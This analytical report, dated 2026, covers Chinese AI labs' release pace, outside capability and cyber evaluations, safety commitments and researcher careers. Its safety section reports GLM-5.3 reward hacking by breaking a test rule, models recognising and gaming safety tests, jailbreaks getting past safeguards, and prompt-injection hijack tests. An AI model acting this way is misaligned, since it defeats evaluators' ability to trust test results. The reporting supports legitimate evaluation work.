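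| Alibaba | about 87 (3) | |

The medians for individual labs are unreliable because each is based on only two to five intervals between releases. By this measure, Moonshot seems to have slowed down in 2026, although it released five models that year and four the year before. The combined figures are more reliable, and they show the median interval shortening by about two weeks.

OpenAI kept almost the same pace in 2025. It launched GPT-4.5 on 27 February, GPT-4.1 on 14 April, GPT-5 on 7 August, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Counting its separate reasoning models, such as o3, would shorten the intervals. Alibaba released its main Qwen models that year in late January, April, July and September.

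OpenAI probably released models faster than the Chinese startups in 2026. In April, Cloudflare's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.6 now available on Workers AI* (2026) compared K2.6 with GPT-5.4. By the time K3.1 Pro came out in October, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1. In those six months, Moonshot released three models after K2.6, and Zhipu and MiniMax released two each. The comparison is rough because some of OpenAI's version numbers belong to cheaper models, but Chinese labs are not alone in releasing a new version every two months.

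### How the counting rule changes the answer

Zhipu's own release list has 17 entries between July 2025 and August 2026, including models for speech, images and reading scanned text. The median interval between entries is 12 days. For the main language models alone, it is about two months. Zhipu moved to a newly pre-trained base model only once in that period, when GLM-5 followed GLM-4.5 after 199 days.

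By this strictest rule, MiniMax took 217 days from M2 to M3 and 185 from M3 to M4, while Moonshot took 370 days from K2 to K3. Google took 316 days from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4, though a new version number from Google may not mean a new base model. The startups' reputation for speed therefore comes mostly from the updates they publish between base models.

GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of such an update. On Zhipu's results call in August 2026, its founder Tang Jie responded to criticism that the company could only do post-training. According to 第一财经, he said GLM-5.3 had the same base model, architecture, and total and active parameter counts as GLM-5.2. Zhipu had spent a month adding long practice tasks and running more reinforcement learning on them. Tang argued that Chinese labs had about 30 trillion to 50 trillion tokens of training data, and that with limited computing power, a bigger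 model would gain little from that data.

Whether GLM-5.3 counts as a new model depends on the purpose of the count. Reinforcement learning gave it different weights from GLM-5.2, and it behaves differently. Zhipu reported a 50% improvement on its own coding test, and the model's new hacking ability delayed the release of its weights. It should count as new for a customer or a safety tester, but not for an investor who wants to know how often Zhipu can afford to pre-train a large model.

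The same question applies to most of the labs' releases. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, notes that Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code share an architecture. Of the 15 releases in 2026, only GLM-5, M3, K3 and M4 were clearly new base models. GLM-5.4 is hard to classify because it was Zhipu's first flagship to use a different design, Loop Transformer.

### What explains the pace

Rivals' launches affected some releases. KrASIA reported that Moonshot hurried out K1.5, which it regarded as a transitional model, when DeepSeek was about to release R1. But the dates don't show that the three labs generally react to one another. From July 2025 they made 23 releases. Three pairs from different labs came within three days of each other (GLM-4.7 and M2.1, GLM-5 and M2.5, and K2.7 Code and GLM-5.2), and random dates would produce two or three such pairs.

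A lab can do little in response to a rival's launch except change its own release date. GLM-4.5 came out 17 days after K2, which gave Zhipu time to improve its post-training but not to build another base model.

In each of the first two pairs, both models came out on the same day, which would be unusual by chance. But each date was shortly before a holiday, three days before Christmas for GLM-4.7 and M2.1 and five days before the Lunar New Year for GLM-5 and M2.5. GLM-4.6 came out the day before China's October holiday, and GLM-4.5 during the 2025 Shanghai AI conference. A holiday or conference gives a lab a deadline, which can explain why a model came out in a particular week, but not why there were five models in a year.

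News can also influence when a lab releases a model. In its June launch statement, reposted as *GLM 5.2 Is Out* (2026), Zhipu regretted that certain frontier models had suddenly become unavailable for non-technical reasons, and presented GLM-5.2 as an open alternative. Zhipu was presumably referring to two models that Anthropic had just withdrawn because of American export controls. It had clearly trained GLM-5.2 before then, so the news can only have affected the launch date and the advertising.

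The link between fundraising and release dates is harder to test, because the labs raised money so often. GLM-4.7 and M2.1 came out less than three weeks before Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares, and K3 came out two weeks before Moonshot closed its July round. Zhipu's share sales in July and September each followed a release by about a month. But if a lab releases a model every two months, any given date will fall about a month after its latest release, on average. A lab doesn't need to be listed to keep up this pace, since Moonshot released as many models in 2026 as its two listed rivals without being listed.

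Post-training has the best support. Moonshot's only releases in the year between K2 and K3 were five updates. But the intervals don't show that updates are quicker to make. In 2026, the median time since a lab's previous release was 49 days for the four new base models and 65 days for ten updates (excluding GLM-5.4). This is probably because a lab trains its next base model while it is still improving the old one.

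The evidence that updates are quick comes from Zhipu's account of the month it spent on GLM-5.3. A quick update can still take a lot of computing, as M4's reinforcement learning did, but MiniMax plans to continue in the same way. Two days after M4's launch, MiniMax's head of developer relations, Ryan Lee, said that M4.1 was already in development and that the company had found a way to expand reinforcement learning further, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026).

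Because developers switch models easily, labs have another reason to release new ones quickly. MiniMax's median interval between releases fell from 133 days to 52 as it began earning most of its revenue from its developer platform instead of its apps. Demand from developers for frequent improvements could explain the change, but this is only one case, and MiniMax also went public and had a larger budget at about the same time. Labs also push customers towards new versions. After launching K3, Moonshot stopped offering K2.5 to newly registered users.

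### Advantage or small steps

Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, told investors on the August call that rivals soon match a lead on any single ranking. Events later that year supported him. K3 had made Moonshot the centre of attention in July, but newer models from Zhipu and DeepSeek had since moved up the rankings, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). Moonshot responded with K3.1 Pro. MiniMax launched M4 41 days later, and the two models tied on a widely followed index of test results.

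In such a market, a lab that released one model a year would spend most of the year behind its competitors. Frequent releases also let a lab learn sooner where its models fail. For example, when developers report that a coding agent stops halfway through long jobs, the lab can add long tasks to the next round of reinforcement learning and fix the problem within two months.

Liu, however, said that what mattered was being able to keep offering more intelligence at a lower cost, and a quick update that briefly tops a ranking does little for that. Updates also create work for customers. A company that has built software on GLM-5.2 has to retest it before moving to GLM-5.3, because a model that is better on average may be worse at that company's task. And while a lab's chips are running reinforcement learning on an old base model, the lab can't use them to train the next one.

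Zhipu doesn't seem to think updates are enough. Three months after Tang defended the size of its models, its managers expected to launch GLM-5.5 in December with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as its current base model (吕, 2026, *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*). K3 and M4 are already nearly that large.

Bigger models may be slowing the labs down. All three had their longest gap between releases of 2026 in the second half of the year: 99 days for Moonshot, 101 for Zhipu and 140 for MiniMax. MiniMax says a persistent shortage of computing power makes very large models especially hard to train. Safety reviews may also have delayed some launches. Three long gaps are too few to establish a trend.

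## What outside tests show: capability and safety

Most outside testers estimated that in 2026 the best models from Zhipu and Moonshot were about four to seven months behind the best American ones. Their models came closest on mathematics and science questions and lagged most on hacking and large programming jobs. Testers also found that the safeguards did little to stop people from using the models to develop cyberattacks.

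### The rankings that drew attention

Kimi K3 made the biggest impression. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs many tests on each new model and combines the results into an Intelligence Index, scored it 57 on 17 July, the day after its launch. K3 ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with the slightly older American models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

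Artificial Analysis also rates models on practical work tasks with Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. K3 scored 1668 and Fable 5 scored 1760. By the usual formula, K3's work would beat Fable 5's in about 37% of comparisons and the work of Moonshot's own K2.6, released three months earlier, in about 94%.

K3 did even better on Arena, a site where people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. It ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In Arena's broader text ranking, it tied with GPT-5.6 Sol. These votes measure what people prefer at a glance, and voters can easily favor a web page that looks good without noticing faults in its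 code.

Moonshot's own results were roughly in line with those from outside tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 tests for which Moonshot had published results. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot's choice of tests slightly favored K3, since it put K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol more often than not, but the results still showed Fable 5, the best American model, in the lead.

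Kimi K3 came second in AA-Briefcase, a private Artificial Analysis test in which models produce documents such as spreadsheets from thousands of input files. It scored 1543 points, behind Fable 5's 1574. K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Moonshot charged less per token than the American labs did for their premium models, but a model can lose that price advantage if it writes more tokens to reach an answer.

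A month before K3, people were talking about Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in agent tasks at about half the running cost. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws in code. Graphistry also suspected that Zhipu had distilled it from American models.

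The lead among the Chinese labs has changed often. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Moonshot's K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index on 18 August 2026, three points above K3's July score, according to SemiAnalysis.

MiniMax was well behind both that summer. Its M3 ranked below a small DeepSeek model that scored 50, as Willison noted. By early December MiniMax had caught up with Moonshot, with its M4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro both scoring 47. Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index in October, so these scores can't be compared with K3's 57.

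### How testers work out a lag in months

Testers measure a Chinese model's lag by scoring all the models on one scale, finding the earliest American model with about the same score, and counting the months between the two releases.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, CAISI, for example, ran nine current tests in mathematics, science, programming and hacking, and added older results. It combined the results using item response theory, a statistical method from school examinations that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, as with Elo, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so the stronger model solves about 91% of the tasks that the weaker one has an even chance of solving.

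GLM-5.2's overall score was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, 187 days (about six months) after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. This lag doesn't mean that Zhipu needed six months to copy GPT-5.2, or that it would need six more to match the best American model of June 2026.

The lag also grows between releases. Zhipu took 59 days to replace GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, and by the end of that period GLM-5.2 was performing at a level an American model had reached eight months earlier.

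Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines dozens of tests into a single score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is set at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones from any country. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Chinese labs made the strongest open-weight models of the summer, so the shorter lag probably means they have gained ground. But part of the difference may arise because the two averages cover different periods and groups of models.

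A gap in points doesn't convert to a lag in months at a fixed rate. The best models have improved by about 15 points a year since 2024, and at that speed an 8-point gap would mean a lag of more than six months, not four. The lag is most likely shorter because American models improved unusually fast in 2026. If so, a four-month lag is a bigger difference in ability than it would have been in 2024.

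| Tester | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |

Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at only 2.7%, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity. That small gap in scores can be consistent with the time lags in all of these estimates. If a test is easy enough for every good model to score above 95%, a model from last year may be only two points behind today's best.

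METR, a research group in California, avoids this problem by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on software tasks to establish how long each task is. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In a preliminary study, METR found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as capable of working alone as the best models from late 2024.

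METR has published much less about the tigers. It says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases because of limited capacity. According to a forum post by louismegatron, METR's first set of results included Kimi K2 Thinking, but its newer set had no Chinese models at the time of the post.

The post argues that a cheap Chinese model can match a leading American one if the user runs it twice. If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a model that succeeds 40% of the time would reach 64% with two attempts. The formula assumes the attempts are independent, but a model that misinterprets a task once will often do so again. The user must also be able to tell which attempt succeeded, which is easy when software tests can check the answer and much harder for something such as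 a market report.

### Why testers reach different answers

How GLM-5.2 compares with American models depends most on the choice of tasks. In CAISI's tests, its results range from a tie with the American models to less than half the score of the best one. The table shows six of the nine tests, with scores in per cent. Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
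|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser engine) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

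On mathematics alone, China appeared to have caught up. On PortBench, however, CAISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6. Zhipu had placed the model between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, based on standard coding tests.

PortBench is the only one of the nine that CAISI keeps private. Questions or answers from public tests may end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. This can happen without cheating, because SWE-Bench Verified uses real bugs from well-known projects on GitHub, and labs train on GitHub. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench and 36 points behind on PortBench, which is what one would expect if GLM-5.2's training data had included some of the public material.

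Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench but trailed it by 17 on PortBench, so an American model also lost ground on the private test. GLM-5.2 did badly on ExploitBench even though that test is public. PortBench and ExploitBench are both hard enough to separate good models from very good ones, and their difficulty may matter as much as whether they are private.

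The evidence of memorisation is more direct for GLM-5.3. Irregular, an AI security company, hid flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. This code gave the model an early clue in some runs and only confirmed what the model had already found in others. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, and cutting off a model's internet access doesn't prevent it.

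Test settings can also change a score. GLM-5.2's mathematics results were 5% to 10% lower when CAISI left out the prompt wording that Zhipu recommends. The model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24% in a second report two weeks later. Small differences between models' scores therefore mean very little when the scores come from different testers.

Testers also have to decide how much work a model may do, and most set the limit in tokens. An attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute. If the limit had been $85 instead, GLM-5.2 could have used almost twice as many tokens or made nearly two attempts.

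CAISI is not a neutral party. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its stated duties include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. Its findings on GLM-5.2 still look fair. It called the model probably the world's strongest open-weight model, checked its test set-up by reproducing two of Zhipu's published results, and reported a lag in hacking ability close to the one the British institute found separately.

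### How well the models can hack

Kimi K3 placed third in July, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments, found it far behind the best American models at cyberattacks.

The main test was ExploitBench, which contains 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to build a working attack, and it earns marks for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models, which the institutes didn't name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The top American models reached the final stage, running any code the attacker wants on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 never reached it.

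K3 did better in a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack route. The British institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable closed model did so in seven.

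An attacker can try more than once. By louismegatron's formula, K3 would need 12 attempts to match a model that succeeds seven times in ten. That many attempts is feasible in a simulation with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but a real company might well notice the first failure.

In UK AISI's earlier study, the lag varied with the kind of hacking. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. In the simulated network it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. The institute warned that the narrowing might not last, because two American models released in April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps it had recorded.

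GLM-5.3 followed in August. Japan's AI safety institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though it still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

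How far GLM-5.3 trailed American models depends on which one it is compared with. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3. Anthropic's researchers compared it with Mythos Preview, only four months older. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that both models could build complete exploits without human help. This shared ability doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 was as good at the task as Mythos Preview.

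### How easily people can misuse them

For most of these tests, the institutes turned off the filters that American companies run alongside their models, to measure the models' full ability. The public gets the filtered versions. A criminal may find a weaker Chinese model that complies with a request more useful than a stronger American one that blocks it, so the lag in months understates what open-weight models offer attackers.

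GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI sent it, such as requests to plan sabotage. It did so even when CAISI used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks without stating a criminal purpose, it refused none of them. It answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

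GLM-5.2 did well on a different kind of safety, resistance to hijacking. An agent that reads someone's email may find hidden instructions in a message, for example to forward private files to a stranger. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this type, hidden in emails, documents and calendar entries, and none worked. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, the model resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. For a business that wants an office assistant, this result matters more than whether the model will write exploits.

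The later models were no more likely to refuse to help with attacks. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the hacking in the joint test, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own filtered models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and sells closed models, so it has an interest in this finding, but the government tests and Irregular's also support it. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 to find and fix flaws.

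These refusal rates are a best case for open-weight models, because CAISI tested the models only with prompts, and anyone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards.

Labs can still act before they publish a model, and both leading startups did so in the second half of 2026. Zhipu let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it released the weights. The two weeks gave defenders a short head start before everyone had the same model. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the companies' strongest hacking models, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out. Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). A model that lacks a skill is safer to publish than one that has the skill but refuses to use it, though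 further training may restore the skill.

GLM-5.3 also broke an explicit rule in one of Irregular's tests. The researchers had forbidden it to reproduce code from memory, but it did so repeatedly and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by ignoring a condition of the task. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could teach a model to do this, and all three labs use a lot of reinforcement learning.

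Tests may also become less reliable as models learn to recognise them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that, within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising that they were being tested to doing so nearly as often as American ones. In one case, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a comment that the scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its results will make it look safer than it is.

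### Safety promises and grades

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework would set out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing one. None of the three Chinese companies met the deadline.

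In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about their work. The two sets overlap a good deal, but companies that signed the Seoul commitments also agreed to hold back a model if they can't keep its risks below limits they set themselves.

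Zhipu's disclosures improved a little during 2026. CAISI noted that the company had published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. With GLM-5.3 two months later, Zhipu published its scores on two hacking tests and explained why it was delaying the release of the model's weights. The Seoul commitments call for decisions like this delay, but Zhipu made it for only one model, whereas a framework would have set the limits in advance.

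The best-known safety grades come from the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute collects public documents and sends each company a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts then grades each company from A to F in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Zhipu got a D in December 2024, an F in July 2025 and a D again that December. Anthropic came first each time but never got more than a C+. Zhipu was the only tiger graded in these three editions, so there are no grades for Moonshot or MiniMax.

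One objection is that such grades reward companies for publishing the relevant documents, especially in English. The panel may never see safety work that a Chinese lab reports to regulators or describes only in Chinese. In July 2025 the institute accepted part of this objection. It said that voluntary self-governance and information sharing were less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already had regulations for advanced AI, so companies had less to promise.

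The objection is a good reason not to read much into the difference between a D and an F, but it applies less to the tests. CAISI and Irregular ran the models themselves, so whether a lab had a well-written policy, or any policy, did not affect the results. Chinese rules also mainly cover what public services may show their users, and they can't control a copy of GLM-5.3 running on a server in another country.

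Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, answers part of the objection. Its English-language reports on AI safety in China cover research, regulation and company practice that foreign graders could easily miss. In 2025 it published a framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory for managing frontier AI risks, which Chinese developers can use as a local model for the document that the Seoul signatories promised. Concordia also launched a platform that monitors Chinese and foreign models for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control.

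## What career records show: where the researchers come from and where they go

The six tigers' founders came from Tsinghua University, Microsoft, Google's Chinese business, SenseTime and Sogou. Most of the researchers they hired probably trained in China, but the most detailed figures are for DeepSeek.

### The founders and what they brought

Tang Jie is a professor in Tsinghua's computer science department, and Zhipu grew out of the department's Knowledge Engineering Laboratory, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. The university connection gave the company colleagues, students to recruit and the research behind the GLM design. Tsinghua still owns 3.5% of Zhipu, according to *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, which sells data on company ownership.

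Tang also mentored Yang Zhilin, who later became a competitor, The Wire China reported. Yang graduated from Tsinghua in 2015 and finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States in four years, about two years faster than usual. He had interned at Google and Meta and could have continued at Stanford or MIT, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). When his supervisor told an Apple executive that Yang was going back to China, the executive suggested he work at Apple's Beijing office, according to 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg article.

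Yang returned to China in 2019 and founded Moonshot in 2023 with three other Tsinghua graduates. At Carnegie Mellon he had led XLNet, a paper that other researchers have cited more than 10,000 times. The international reputation he gained there probably helped when he asked investors for money before he had a product.

Yan Junjie was a vice-president of SenseTime, deputy head of its research institute and chief technology officer of its smart-city business. He also led the development of the company's software for training deep-learning systems, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). These roles gave him experience with engineering and paying customers as well as research.

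The founding teams of MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan each had close ties to one previous employer (SenseTime, Microsoft and Sogou, respectively), according to *Forget the Leaderboard* (Tech Buzz China, 2026), which introduces an online map of careers at Chinese AI labs. Such teams can start work quickly because their members already know each other's strengths. Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, also had long experience of running a consumer product at Sogou.

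Microsoft's influence went well beyond StepFun. Its Beijing laboratory, Microsoft Research Asia, opened in 1998 and trained many of the country's computer scientists. WireScreen found that 16 of the 52 leading figures in Chinese AI listed by The Wire China in February 2025 had worked at Microsoft. They include StepFun's founder Jiang Daxin, its chairman Yin Qi, and Kai-Fu Lee. Journalists chose the 52 for their prominence, so the list favours people with long careers. Lee also chairs a venture capital firm, Sinovation Ventures, so he knew how to raise money before he started 01.AI.

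None of these founders brought a large supply of computing power, as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng did.

### Who writes DeepSeek's papers

The most thorough study of a Chinese lab's staff is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), published by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Zegart and Johnston traced where the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers had worked or studied over time, using OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that records the institutions authors give on their papers. Their June 2026 update, also published by the Hoover Institution, added DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 papers.

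| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People credited | 223 | 356 |
| With known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At a US institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per person | 249 | 681 |

Of the 49 researchers with American experience in the first study, 31 had spent just one year in the United States. Nineteen had started in China, gone abroad and come back, and another 11 had started in the United States and ended up in China. In the update, 70% of the people who had moved between countries were now in China.

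The percentages leave out people whose affiliations are unknown. There were 85 such people in 2026, so the true share who had worked only in China could be between 41% and 65%. The percentages also count many people who were not researchers. The V3 paper's 197 authors include 30 people who labelled data and 17 who worked in business or compliance.

OpenAlex also appears to have mixed up people with the same name, a common problem with Chinese names in Roman letters. Zegart and Johnston list Liang among people who had moved back and forth between China and the United States, but Tech Buzz China found no American or other Western lab in his career. Zegart and Johnston also place some of DeepSeek's authors at Boston Children's Hospital and other American medical institutions, and count Bingxuan Wang, Peiyi Wang and Ruiqi Ge among those who had stayed in the United States. But DeepSeek's December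 2025 author list, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), includes all three and doesn't mark any of them as having left the company.

These mistakes mostly credit people with foreign experience they never had, so the share who trained entirely in China is probably higher than in the table. The opposite error also occurs, because someone who took a master's degree abroad without publishing anything would appear to have trained entirely in China.

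Zegart and Johnston also argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press had assumed. They compared DeepSeek's authors with the 265 people credited on an OpenAI report about its o1 model. The typical OpenAI author had more citations, 338 against 249, but DeepSeek's authors did slightly better on a measure that rewards having several well-cited papers. This evidence is weak if some of the papers were written by other people, and the DeepSeek authors' average of 61 publications each is suspiciously high for a young company. The later rise in their citations is also weak evidence of experience, because R1 is a famous paper with 194 authors, each of whom gets credit for all its citations.

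### The researchers the tigers can hire

There is less evidence about the tigers. Tech Buzz China's map covers leading researchers at 12 labs, including all six tigers. It shows 27 links to Tsinghua, more than to the next three universities combined. About 63% of the researchers had some record of studying in China, but the map relies on public profiles, so some of the others may have studied there too. *Fast context for a fast-moving field*, a similar directory of 61 people, warns that gaps in public information can make a person look less important than they are.

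Larger studies describe the pool of researchers from which all the labs hire. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, sampled more than 10,000 authors whose papers were accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It counted each author as coming from the country where they earned their first degree.

By this measure, 57% of the authors came from China. Of that group, 69% worked in China, up from 57% in 2022. China employed 41% of all the authors and the United States 34%. In 2022 the United States had led by 46% to 27%. The authors who had taken their first degree in China and also worked there made up 39% of the total (57% × 69%). They were almost all of the 41% who worked in China, so Chinese labs hire very few foreigners at this level.

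The change came mainly from people who never left China. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) tracked 100 researchers from China who were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, three had gone to other countries and only ten, including Yang, had moved to Chinese institutions. Of these ten, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors, so a small number of returns had a large effect.

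More researchers may return later. Tech Buzz China, working with a group called the China Research Collective, found that Chinese AI researchers who go abroad tend to come back after seven to ten years. It also counted at least five senior people who returned from American labs in 2025 and 2026. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) reports that Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, attributes the overall shift to pressure from the American side and to the appeal of companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Reasons can also be personal. A researcher who studied at MIT and then joined Zhipu said on a podcast that he had come home for his wife, 凤凰网 reports.

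Data on NeurIPS authors mostly shows the supply of talent. Many of these authors work at universities, and engineers who keep a lab's chips running may never write a conference paper.

### Staff numbers, ages and pay

MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025, with an average age of 29. Nearly 74% of them, or about 285 people, worked in research and development, which is only slightly more than the number credited on OpenAI's o1 report. By June 2026 the company had 568 full-time staff. Zhipu was larger, with 1,094 permanent employees at the end of 2025, probably in part because of its installation business.

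Zhipu's staff cost it 1.36 billion yuan in 2025, including 558 million yuan in shares. The average per person was about 1.25 million yuan ($175,000), or about 740,000 yuan (a little over $100,000) without the shares. In 2024, Zhipu gave out only 24 million yuan in shares. Employees cannot sell their shares until 2027, which gives them a reason to stay.

MiniMax's staff costs in the first half of 2026, also including shares, were equivalent to about $243,000 per person a year. The true figure was probably higher, because the company was growing and the calculation uses the number of staff at the end of the period. MiniMax may pay more than Zhipu partly because more of its staff are researchers. Both averages include sales and office staff, so they are a poor guide to what either company offers a leading researcher whom ByteDance or an American lab also wants.

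Job advertisements allow a more direct comparison with American labs. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) examined vacancies at Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba. For technical jobs, the Chinese companies asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, while American labs asked for 5.5. The Chinese average counts campus recruitment as requiring no experience. Among advertisements that gave a number, the Chinese average was 3.4 years, which is closer to the American average but still below it.

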